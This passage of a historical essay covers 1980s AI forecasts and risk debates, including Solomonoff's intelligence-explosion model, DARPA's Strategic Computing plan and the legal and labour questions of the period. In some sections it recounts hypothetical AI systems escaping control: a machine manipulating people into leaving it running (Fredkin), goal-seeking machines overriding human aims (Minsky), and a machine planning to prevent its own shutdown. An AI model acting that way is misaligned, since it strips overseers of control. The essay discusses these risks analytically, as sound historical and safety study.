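
In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on making machines learn from data, set out seven milestones. The last column gives the years that follow from his estimates, assuming that the general theory takes his more likely range of 2 to 25 years and that "a few years" means three.

| Milestone | His estimate | Approximate years |
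|---|---|---|
| A. The Dartmouth summer meeting, which began modern AI research | Already past | 1956 |
| B. A general theory of problem solving, including learning and forming new concepts | 1 to 50 years, more probably 2 to 25 | 1987–2010 |
| C. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| D. A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same | 1992–2020 |
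| E. A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in several fields | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
| F. Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G. Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

If his full range for Milestone B is used, the last date could be as late as about 2069. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, for which he had no trend to extrapolate. He thought too few people were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems was drawing away bright students. There was also little sign of machines improving themselves. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields, but Lenat had not got it to find good rules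 of thumb for its own use.

Solomonoff was more confident about hardware. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, and that the cost would halve every four years. After 20 years, or five halvings, it would be about $312,500. His starting price was close to Moravec's forecast, which implied $10 million by 1983, but he expected much slower progress from there. Jastrow's rate lay between the two:

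| Writer | Past trend | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | An electronic switch gets ten times cheaper every 5 years | 15 years |
| Jastrow | Computers get ten times more powerful every 8 years | 24 years |
| Solomonoff | Computing gets twice as cheap every 4 years | 40 years |

The forecasts differed partly because the forecasters did not all measure the same thing. Each treated his own curve as the one that mattered, and the choice of curve alone could change a forecast by 25 years.

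### What happens when machines join the researchers

Solomonoff also tried to put Good's intelligence explosion into equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the amount spent each year on machine researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Then

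dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The equation for c means that spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The equation for x means that the percentage rate at which computing improves is proportional to the number of researchers. With people alone (c = 1), the price halves every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and therefore

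dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Growth here depends on c², so c reaches infinity after a finite time. If growth were proportional to c, the community would grow exponentially but never become infinite. c takes about 4½ years to reach infinity for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21½ years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the process take less than five times as long.

To find a date, Solomonoff asked when 10,000 machines equal to human brains would cost $100 million. At his rate this would take about 40 years, until 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinite point at about 2036. Solving the equation shows how late most of the growth comes:

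| Years after the start | Size of the research community |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2 times the original |
| 9.8 | 10 times |
| 10.9 | 100 times |
| 11.0 | Infinite |

Observers would see the community double in five years, a fast but manageable pace, and would have about a year between the tenfold and hundredfold points.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely. The critical assumption, he wrote, was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that this would continue beyond the technologies already in sight.

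The equations also assume that a researcher always produces the same percentage improvement, however much others have already discovered. Moravec's price data give a reason to doubt this. Far more people worked on computers in 1976 than in 1950, so prices should have fallen at an accelerating rate if Solomonoff's equation had held throughout. Instead, they fell at a fairly steady rate.

If each halving of the price instead takes twice as much research as the one before, the equation for x becomes d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x, and growth is only exponential. With the same budget, the community is a little under four times its original size after 11 years. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Neither Good nor Solomonoff gave an argument on this point, but Solomonoff's equations show what would have to be true for an explosion to happen.

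He added two corrections after finishing the paper. His estimated price for a brain-sized machine might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years at the rate of progress he assumed. But ideas could pass between the parts of one large machine much faster than between separate scientists, so a smaller machine might equal the whole scientific community.

### Solomonoff on too much technology at once

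Solomonoff wrote that a hundred times as many researchers could make a century of discoveries in a single year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers appearing together. People had managed nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it.

He suggested having the machines explain each new technology, and said that people would be foolish to use any that nobody could understand. Machines could also predict the results of social policies, but he saw that announcing a prediction can make it come true. If either of two predictions would come true once announced, and one would lead to many injuries and the other to none, somebody has to choose which to announce. He proposed giving the machine ethical guidelines for making that choice or having a person decide.

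This gives the adviser a great deal of power, because it can choose the outcome by choosing which prediction to make. The machine Good imagined in 1970 took control by giving this kind of advice. Solomonoff considered the possibility that people might bias the machine by feeding it selected data, and his remedy was to let it see all the available information. That does not address the danger of a machine with aims of its own.

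His warning depends on how fast discoveries come once machines do the research, so it would be equally serious if they started in 2136 instead of 2036.

### Good's question about ethics

In 1982 Good considered how to design an ethical machine and observed that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution". *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his suggestion that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve those problems, though he said only that this approach could not be ruled out.

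The suggestion is attractive because people may never be ready if they must settle ethics before they build the machine, whether the machine is possible in 20 years or in 200. So the suggestion didn't depend on an early date, although an early date made settling ethics first look even less practical.

Good's plan requires a machine that is safe enough to ask about ethics before it has the answer. It must reply honestly and wait while people consider the reply. People would also need to recognise a good answer. Solutions to many mathematical problems are much easier to check than to find, but philosophers have no agreed test for answers to ethical questions. The plan might still work with a more modest machine that can set out arguments and objections but can't act on them. The machine would then be helping people with ethics, and they would still have to keep it under control in the meantime.

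Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already raised a practical objection to a similar idea of John McCarthy's. Fredkin said that asking an artificial intelligence what to do assumes that "the good guys" have it first.

### Minsky on telling a machine what to do

Marvin Minsky worried more about what people would ask of the machine. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a novel about a struggle for control of a computer network, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would describe what they wanted, perhaps with gestures or examples, and an intelligent program would work out how to do it. He saw three risks in this.

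The more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more ways it has to misinterpret the goal, and people may not notice the mistake until it is too late to turn back. Minsky compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. The NASA team had wanted machines to be more intelligent so that they would not take orders too literally. A more intelligent machine should understand orders better, but it can also find methods that nobody thought to forbid.

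The next risk Minsky described was self-deception. He thought that minds have no pure, consistent wishes, although people like to believe that they know what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. If he was right, a better language for giving instructions would solve only part of the problem, because the instructions would still be confused or contradictory.

The last risk, which he called the "ultimate" one, was that people would be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful, partly to save the effort of deciding what to want. He suggested that many people, if a genie offered them three wishes, would first ask what they wanted most. Such machines could put their own goals ahead of people's after "the slightest accident of careless design." His examples came from fiction, including Jack Williamson's robots, which protect people so thoroughly that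 people lose their freedom.

Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* dates the original text to 1983 and adds a later remark by Minsky that Drexler remembered from around 1990. In Drexler's recollection, Minsky said that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers. This danger would arise even though the goal is harmless and the machine has understood it perfectly.

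Minsky gave no date in the epilogue, and his argument didn't depend on one. In 1981 he had been quoting a range of four to 400 years. He had also told the historian Pamela McCorduck, for her 1979 book, that some people should be working on whether AI would turn out to be a disaster, even if that disaster was decades away.

### Fredkin's case for working together

Fredkin, whose views also appear in McCorduck's book, expected machines eventually to have independent goals, and he thought it would be very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than its owner as a slave. He didn't trust the off switch either, because a clever machine could make people want to leave it running by occasionally offering them a cure for a disease, whatever its real motives were. The NASA team's switch would then fail because people would choose not to use it.

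He worried most about who would build the machine. He said that five dollars could buy a better computer than five million dollars had bought 20 years earlier. The price had fallen a millionfold, which amounts to halving every year. If this continued, a newspaper boy could soon afford the hardware for AI, and a single gifted person might develop it in private. He thought that governments could not license computers, and that anyone who gave up the research would leave it to others, including the Soviet Union.

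Fredkin therefore wanted people to develop AI in the way that promised to be best "for all of society". His reasoning implied that this had to be an international effort, because a responsible American programme would not prevent a careless one elsewhere. He also thought society would need AI to detect anyone building it secretly. This resembles Drexler's case for active shields and has the same drawback, because the defence requires people to build the technology they fear.

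His proposal is hard to reconcile with his forecast. Cooperation between governments can cover a few large laboratories, but not every newspaper boy, so it would have to succeed while the hardware was still expensive. This is one of the few arguments of the period in which an early date mattered, though the relevant date was when the necessary computers would become cheap, not when somebody would build the first intelligent machine.

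Fredkin's colleagues told him to wait until artificial intelligence was more obviously on its way. He replied that it would then be too late, because a machine could go through in hours what had taken human society tens of thousands of years, and a laboratory such as Stanford's might suddenly have immense power. If he was right about the speed, nobody could safely wait for clear signs, however distant the machine seemed. If progress was slower, as in the version of Solomonoff's model where discoveries get harder, the advice to wait was more reasonable.

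### Was it acceptable for machines to replace people?

Good, Minsky and Fredkin thought people should try to keep machines serving human purposes. Moravec thought people would fail at this in the long run and should not mind too much.

He predicted failure on economic grounds. Machines would be cheaper to make and maintain than people, and could operate in space without air or gravity. Communities with more machines would therefore grow faster, and people would become "a parasitic drag". If two communities start out equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the faster one is about 100 times as large after a century.

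This shows that people could become a tiny share of the population, but not that they would die out, since the slower community has also grown more than a hundredfold. Because the ratio of people to machines approached zero, Moravec concluded that human culture, but not human genes, would inherit the universe. That conclusion also requires assuming that the machines would take what people needed to live. Whether they would do so depends on their goals and on who owns the resources, both of which Good and Minsky wanted to settle in advance.

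Moravec did not mind this because he thought machines would be humanity's descendants in every way that mattered. He argued that individuals die anyway and survive only through their children and their culture. The machines could preserve that culture, along with the information in human minds and genes, and could even recreate people if they had a reason to. He thought they "probably should" do this for their own benefit, but he did not guarantee that they would.

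For anyone who still wanted to survive in person, he proposed moving minds into computers:

1. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 nerve cells.
2. It writes a program that imitates the clump and connects the program to the surrounding brain.
3. The patient presses a button to switch between the clump and the program. If there is no noticeable difference, the surgeon removes the clump.
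4. The surgeon repeats this until the program has replaced the whole brain.

The transferred mind could run a thousand times as fast, make copies of itself and travel by radio. But Moravec expected transferred minds to exchange memories and skills until they gradually lost their individuality, so the procedure would not preserve for long the separate self the patient had wanted to save. Jastrow also imagined people transferring their minds into machines.

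The disagreement depends on whether people value knowledge and culture or the lives of particular people. Machines could carry on knowledge and culture very well, but they could continue particular lives only if the transfer really preserves the person and everyone is offered it. Good had valued a world of unconscious machines at zero, however complex it was, and Moravec's reason for comfort fails if people leave such a world behind.

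Moravec also argued that slowing the growth of machines would be suicidal, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the death of the Sun would threaten humanity, and only a larger and more capable civilisation could cope. *AI Risk & Opportunity* places this argument in his 1988 book, but the 1978 essay already makes it in almost the same words. The argument is a good reason to develop such machines eventually but a poor reason to hurry, because the Sun will last for billions of years and asteroids big enough to destroy humanity are extremely rare. Spending an extra century on keeping the machines safe would add very little to either danger. A virus could come much sooner, but people could prepare for that without first building their own successors.

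## Expert systems and concerns about law, work and war, 1981–1985

While Moravec and Solomonoff were estimating when machines would match the brain, the governments of Japan and the United States started programmes to build intelligent machines within about ten years. Most of these machines would be bigger, faster versions of the expert systems companies were already selling. They raised more practical questions than Good or the NASA team had asked, such as who could check a program's advice, who would pay for its mistakes, and whether it should have any part in a nuclear war.

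### Japan's Fifth Generation

The first four generations of computers used valves, then transistors, then simple integrated circuits, then chips with many thousands of transistors. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981 and begun in 1982, aimed to change what computers could do as well as what they were made of. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), the new machines would understand speech and ordinary language, interpret pictures, draw on large stores of knowledge and solve problems by inference. The plan covered ten years, so the machines were due in the early 1990s.

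The Japanese talked of doing most of the programming in logic. In a logic programming language, the programmer states facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in an ordinary language the programmer lists the steps for the computer to carry out. Logic programming suits expert systems, but somebody still has to supply the rules. Michie and Johnston noted that Japan had little experience of such systems and still had "a few details to work out".

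Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in the West with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They presented the project as a challenge to American industry, argued that the wealth of nations would come to depend on knowledge, and urged the United States to start a national effort of its own. Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had led work on some of the first expert systems and knew the technology as well as anybody, but he had also helped to found companies that sold it.

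Feigenbaum remarked that Japan had little anxious debate about the social effects of intelligent machines. He attributed this to Shinto's reverence for objects, an explanation that is hard to test. A book warning Americans that they were about to fall behind was unlikely to encourage a long debate in the United States either.

### The Strategic Computing programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-term research for the American military, announced its own programme in October 1983. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) put the cost at about $600 million over the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Activity would peak around the end of the decade. The agency chose three military applications that would force researchers to improve the underlying technology:

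| Application | What it would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Plan a route, drive up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, and find and report targets | 6,500 rules, and a vision system running 10 to 100 billion instructions a second |
| Pilot's associate | Talk with the pilot, take over routine tasks and give advice on enemy tactics | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems, running perhaps 100 times as fast as existing ones |
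| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Suggest what the enemy intends, propose plans, simulate their outcomes and write orders for the plan the commander picks | 20,000 rules, and 10 billion instructions a second |

The parts these systems shared also had targets. For speech, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the computers were meant to understand 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place, as fast as people spoke.

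DARPA wrote that existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while the vehicle had to apply 7,000 a second. Its vision system had to be 250 to 3,300 times as fast as the most powerful conventional computers, which ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. At the rate Moravec usually assumed, a tenfold improvement every five years, reaching that speed would take 12 to 18 years. DARPA hoped to get there sooner with parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and use less than a kilowatt.

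Software was a bigger uncertainty. DARPA listed common sense among the kinds of knowledge that expert systems could already capture, but Michie and Johnston wrote that common-sense reasoning had been the field's central technical challenge for 25 years and still was. Time reported that an early version of the vehicle, which cost $900,000, confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections.

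### Advice that nobody could check

In 1983 Danny Kopec, a chess master and computer scientist, and Donald Michie wrote a paper for the European Community on the mismatch between how machines represent a problem and the concepts people use to think about it. They warned that people would depend on programs whose decisions they could not follow, and proposed building programs around human concepts from the start. Michie developed the argument in his book with Johnston, which includes an example from chess.

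Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had programmed a computer to work out the best move in each of the about four million possible chess positions with a king and queen against a king and rook, and to store the answers in a table. In theory the side with the queen nearly always wins. At a conference in 1977, Thompson invited two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against the program. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a winning one. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which players learn never to do. When they asked why it had made a move, the only answer was that the move was in the table.

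The program was working perfectly, but Michie and Johnston worried about a similar one controlling air traffic. If it suddenly sent flights from the East Coast to Dallas, its supervisors would not be able to tell whether it had found an excellent solution or broken down.

A program can also be hard to follow because it gives too much information. If it searches through millions of possible futures instead of looking up an answer, and then prints every step of its reasoning, nobody can read the result. The authors estimated that a person makes about 18 mental distinctions a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. They wanted programs to stay in what they called the "human window", between the huge table and the huge search, where they use about as much memory and calculation as a person could.

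Some of their evidence came from machines with no AI. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators made the situation worse because they were confused. A highly automated Dutch steel mill produced less than older plants. Its operators didn't understand how the computer controlled the process and couldn't see the steel, so they stepped in too late. These cases are good evidence that people manage badly when they can't tell what a system is doing, but weaker evidence for the human window, because better displays might have solved the problem.

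Michie and Johnston argued that a friendlier display would not be enough for complex problems. They preferred expert systems, such as the medical program Mycin, which could answer "How did you work that out?" They accepted that a program built to be understood might perform worse, but thought this was acceptable because computers were getting cheaper.

Cheaper computers don't settle the matter if making a program understandable makes it less accurate. Suppose an opaque medical program is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and an understandable one is wrong in 8. If doctors can follow the second program's reasoning and catch half of its mistakes, only 4 remain, so it is better. If they catch only a quarter, 6 remain, so the opaque program is better. The authors mention a real program for diagnosing severe abdominal pain that couldn't explain its conclusions. The authors thought it might save lives,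 but doctors used it only because their superiors insisted.

DARPA also claimed that expert systems were not "black boxes", because they could explain their reasoning. The British philosopher Margaret Boden criticized such explanations in a paper for a conference near Vienna, which appears in Trappl and Vasko (1983), *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. She pointed out that the programs could only list the rules that had led to a conclusion. They couldn't relate the conclusion to the subject as a whole or adapt the explanation to what the user knew. The rules might also misrepresent how the human expert worked. Studies of eye movements had found that expert radiologists don't scan X-rays the way they say they do.

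Boden added that as programmers add rules one by one, the interactions between them become too hard to control, and the program becomes less reliable and less intelligible. DARPA's battle manager would have ten times as many rules as an average expert system, so the number of pairs that might conflict would rise from about 2 million to 200 million. Most pairs would be unrelated, but nobody could check them all by hand. An explanation that lists a few dozen of the rules would not reveal that one of them was there by mistake.

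Boden wanted clear documentation of what each program did and how, because some programs had taken years to write and their programmers had since retired or died. Such documentation would help with any large program, intelligent or not.

### Who would be liable for a robot?

Lawyers and political scientists started from the harm that machines might do. Lehman-Wilzig (1981), in *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, divided harmful behaviour by intelligent machines into four categories, with examples from research and science fiction. He looked for principles in existing law that courts could apply to each category. He considered both abilities that machines already had and those that researchers had proved possible only in theory.

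This was a sensible way to begin, because the law could already hold the maker of a faulty product, the keeper of a dangerous animal and the employer of a careless worker liable for harm, each for different reasons. A robot that crushes someone because of a bad weld is like the faulty product. One that has learned a harmful habit from its surroundings is more like the animal, since its owner may know more about the habit than its maker does.

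In "Artificial Intelligence: Some Legal Approaches and Implications" (AI Magazine, 1983), Marshall Willick asked whether the machine itself could be a legal person and considered the analogies judges might use to decide. Companies are the most useful analogy. They feel nothing, but the law treats them as persons so that they can own property, make contracts and pay damages. Courts could therefore make a machine a legal person for convenience long before anyone knew whether it was conscious. But a machine with no money of its own couldn't pay damages, and its makers might be glad to let it take the blame.

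Robert Freitas, who had designed the NASA team's growing lunar factory, was also a lawyer. His jokey article for law students, Freitas (1985), *The Legal Rights of Robots*, assumed that advanced machines were close. He expected personal robots that could climb stairs, wash dishes and obey spoken commands to be widely available by 2005, and a cheap robot to be an option in most new homes by 2010. He also reported that NASA's self-copying machines could be developed in 20 years for less than $10 billion.

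His cases about existing machines are more useful than his forecasts. In 1979 a one-ton robot made by Litton Industries killed a warehouse worker. The worker's family sued the company and won $10 million without needing a new theory of robots.

In two aircraft cases, American courts treated a pilot's failure to use the autopilot, or decision to switch it off in a crisis, as possible evidence of negligence. Freitas thought these were the first rulings to recognise a robot's judgement as better than a person's. That goes too far, since a pilot can also be negligent for ignoring an altimeter, which has no judgement. But the rulings do matter for human control, because people who risk being sued for overriding a machine will be slower to do it, even when they have a working switch.

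Freitas suggested that if robots had rights, they should also have to meet the standard of a "reasonable computer", meaning the competence of other systems of the same generation. Even if robots had no rights, courts could use this standard to decide whether a manufacturer's product was worse than it should have been. The standard offers little protection when a whole generation of machines has the same fault.

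Punishment was a harder problem because a robot's program can be copied or moved to another body. A robot might commit a crime while running an aggressive program and be running a gentle one when the police catch it. Freitas asked whether every copy of the aggressive program would then be guilty, and whether erasing it would satisfy people's sense of justice. The NASA team had also wondered about machine rights, but Freitas pointed out that copying upsets ordinary ideas of guilt as well. These puzzles arise only once machines can choose between right and wrong.

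### Nilsson on work and income

Nils Nilsson of SRI International believed that AI would drastically reduce the need for human labour, a much larger effect than expert systems could have had in 1984. In Nilsson (1984), *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, he argued that people should welcome this, since most would probably rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He thought they feared it because jobs gave them both an income and a rewarding use for their time. If society could find other ways to provide both, he thought, people would welcome unemployment.

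Nilsson based this on a forecast. He wrote that many AI scientists believed machines would inevitably match and then surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which meant some time between 2004 and 2034. Readers attacked both the forecast and his remedies in *Letters to the Editor*, in the magazine of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Robert Park, from Ohio, had tried the sentence on friends who knew nothing about computers, and a typical reply was that the scientists had been "watching too much television".

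David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania objected that after 50 years of automation, far more people had jobs than in the 1930s. He expected both employment and unemployment to continue, with much misery for displaced workers. He thought Nilsson was offering fantasies to people whose real problem was a lack of power, and asked how often factory workers had voted on whether to automate.

History supports Drager if machines keep replacing only some kinds of work, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if they could do nearly everything. Even then, as Simon had argued in 1960, people might keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest. But if a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that. People could therefore stay in work and still become poor, so Nilsson was right to treat income and employment as separate problems.

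Nilsson replied that Drager's vote offered too few choices. Workers could keep a dull job and its income, or lose both. He wanted a third option, in which the extra output would pay for an income that did not depend on work. Joop Schopman, of the University of Utrecht, had already argued that the owners of fully automated factories would move to countries with lower taxes, so no country could solve the problem alone. Nilsson answered only that Schopman had no solution of his own.

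Boden expected AI to destroy many manufacturing and clerical jobs within a shorter period. She thought it would create others, partly by freeing people for teaching, nursing and other caring work, but did not know whether there would be enough. Her forecast is easier to defend than Nilsson's because it doesn't require a machine that can do everything. It also made preparation harder, because nobody could say how many people would need help or when.

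### Nuclear warning and battle management

DARPA wanted intelligent computers partly because ordinary ones couldn't handle unexpected situations. Its plan describes a recent conflict in which a radar had to follow enemy aircraft automatically. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent planes in groups of four that suddenly flew off in different directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was simple, but programmers back home took several days to work it out and send new software to the field. DARPA argued that an expert system would adapt more easily because its users could quickly change the rules.

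Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility drew the opposite lesson about unexpected events. The group began in 1981 as an e-mail discussion among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, where the runaway worm was created, and became a formal organisation in 1983. Three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of the Strategic Computing plan in 1984. They argued that AI programs, like all others, can act wrongly in situations their designers did not foresee, and that the plan would encourage false confidence in them. They concluded that people should not rely on such programs for decisions that could lead to nuclear war.

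The radar story supports them at least as much as it supports DARPA. Changing a rule quickly helps only after somebody has noticed the problem and found a solution, and in a nuclear war there might be no second attempt. A hurried change may also conflict with other rules. The battle manager would revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting, when nobody would have time to test the changes.

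The critics worried most about speed. DARPA wrote that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, even though the situation would be complex and unpredictable. Missile defence was not one of the three demonstrations, but the agency expected much of the battle-management technology to be useful for it.

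Michie and Johnston report that American forces received three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. One occurred when an operator fed an exercise tape into the live system, and another when a single chip failed. The last apparently came from an attempt to reproduce the chip failure. People cancelled all three alerts within minutes.

Three alerts in eight months is a rate of 4.5 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack was 1 per cent a year and that the system would certainly detect it. Then only about one alert in 450 would be real. The time people spent checking each alert was therefore the most valuable part of the system, and an automatic response would remove it.

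Better reasoning would not have solved the problem of the exercise tape. An expert system given realistic but false data could draw the conclusion that the data supported and explain each step. In a 1985 paper, Smith described an older false alarm, from 1960, when an early-warning radar in Greenland detected the rising Moon and reported a massive attack. He pointed out that checking a program can show that it does what its designers specified, but not that they specified the right thing. Designers also cannot find what they left out of a missile defence by testing it against a real attack.

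DARPA's best answer was that people make mistakes too, especially when they have too much information, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. A pilot's associate that manages the hydraulics could leave the pilot free to think, and the pilot can take over if it fails. In battle management, the commander would still pick the plan, but only from those the program had proposed, and using its estimates of what the enemy wanted and what each plan would achieve. A commander under pressure might in effect let the program decide. A battle-management program could therefore have as much influence as the advice-giving machine in Good's story, even without any aims of its own.

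### Which concerns depended on advanced AI?

Each of these practical concerns had one part that applied to existing machines and another that assumed much better ones:

| Concern | Already a problem by 1985 | Depended on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque advice | Control rooms, automated factories and medical programs that gave no explanations | Computer networks that run whole cities and set their own goals |
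| Law | Injuries by industrial robots, and pilots who overrode the autopilot | Rights, guilt and punishment for machines |
| Work | Automation of particular factory and office jobs | A general end to the need for human labour |
| War | False alerts and software that failed when the enemy did something new | Programs good enough to manage a battle or a missile defence safely |

Unlike the other dangers, the danger from military programs would be greatest if the forecasts were wrong and commanders believed them anyway. A country might then hand over a decision that a program wasn't capable of making. The NASA team's machines that people couldn't unplug, by contrast, would be dangerous if the forecasts were right.

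The remedies also differed. The off switch that the NASA team wanted would have been little use against a false alert in an automatic missile defence, because the system might act before anyone could reach the switch. Taking the program out of the decision or slowing the decision down would have worked better. Michie and Johnston also suggested that governments might one day refuse to certify important systems that people could not understand, much as they refuse to license unsafe cars. Governments could have begun checking systems this way in 1985 without first settling when machines would become intelligent.

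Michie and Johnston also considered the more distant danger. They imagined city networks bargaining with one another until, by 2500 or 3000, people lived in them like fleas on dogs. But they thought that the "ultra-clever" machine, which performs one task very efficiently by methods nobody can follow, would cause trouble long before the ultraintelligent machine that Good and Fredkin had described. Their remedy could help with both dangers. People can more easily catch a machine that plans to prevent its own shutdown if they can follow its reasoning, provided that its explanation is true.

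## How widely the forecasts were believed, and why interest faded, 1982–1993

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machine intelligence as something they might soon see. Someone who reads only the forecasts and warnings of the early 1980s could easily conclude instead that most people expected intelligent machines within a few decades.

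### The case that the boom was about narrow programs

The boom had a real commercial basis in programs that did not need common sense. By 1986 a program called R1, which worked out the details of customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

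Muehlhauser also looked at the business press. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether AI researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough" comparable to the Industrial Revolution. He thinks this was just a hook, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The article predicted that computer thought would need many more years and several breakthroughs to rise "above the idiot level". Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that he feared a fad, followed by great disappointment. In 1984 the same journalist reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale AI researcher, thought expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

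Muehlhauser also cites as evidence a collection of 65 published forecasts, which includes only three that individuals made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

### Forecasts missing from the count

The count is a poor measure of opinion. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, gathered the original 95 entries. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, editors later cut the list to 65 by removing survey results, duplicates and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, among other things. Muehlhauser suspected that people with different social contacts would have found different forecasts, and he had come across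 several that were not in the collection.

At least four more texts from the period give a rough date. In one of them, *Predictions on our computerized future* (1984), Clive Sinclair, a British maker of home computers, expected engineers to be able to assemble a machine as complex as the brain in perhaps 10 or 20 years. He thought that making it intelligent might then take a long time, but he was certain that machines would surpass people "in decades, not centuries". He wrote that some people would try to stop this and would fail.

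| Forecaster | Written | What the forecaster expected |
|---|---|---|
| Jastrow | Late 1970s | Silicon intelligence begins to match the human brain in the 1990s |
| Nilsson | 1984 | Machines match people within 20 to 50 years, which he gave as the view of many AI scientists |
| Sinclair | 1984 | Machines surpass people within decades |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | A machine about as good as a person in several fields, between about 1995 and 2023 on his likelier estimates |

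The rule about repeat forecasts also hides how often Moravec wrote on the subject, and his dates depended on what he was predicting. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, expected computers as powerful as the brain in about a decade, at great cost, but "truly smart machines" only by 2010. He reached 2010 by comparing technology with evolution. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first nerve cells to worms, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he allowed another 30 years for the last step. The even spacing comes from his choice of milestones, so it is no reason to expect the next step to take as long as the one before.

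Other texts can't be counted because they give no usable date. Vinge wrote "soon" in his 1983 column, and the account of Jastrow's book *The Enchanted Loom* in The New York Review of Books uses the same word. Christopher Evans wrote "eventually". Minsky gave a range of four to 400 years, which is so wide that it fits almost any opinion.

Adding the four missing forecasts more than doubles the count but doesn't overturn Muehlhauser's conclusion. Jastrow was an astronomer and Sinclair a businessman. Solomonoff complained that too few people in AI were working on general theory, which one would expect if the field was busy with narrow programs. Nilsson's remark is harder to dismiss, because he was a leading AI researcher describing his colleagues. But Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005, so Nilsson's "many" was probably his impression.

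Published forecasts may also make the period look more optimistic than it was, because people with a surprising forecast have more reason to publish it than people who expect little to happen. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups. In about half the comparisons, the surveys gave dates around a decade later.

At least one large project of the boom aimed at general intelligence, though most of the industry was selling something else. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column on the history of computing in *Communications of the ACM*, describes Douglas Lenat's program Cyc. Lenat wanted to give it enough everyday knowledge to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that entering this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. An American industrial consortium, set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, paid for the work.

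### The "Dark Ages" panel

The best record of what AI researchers were telling one another is a panel discussion at their 1984 national conference in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript.

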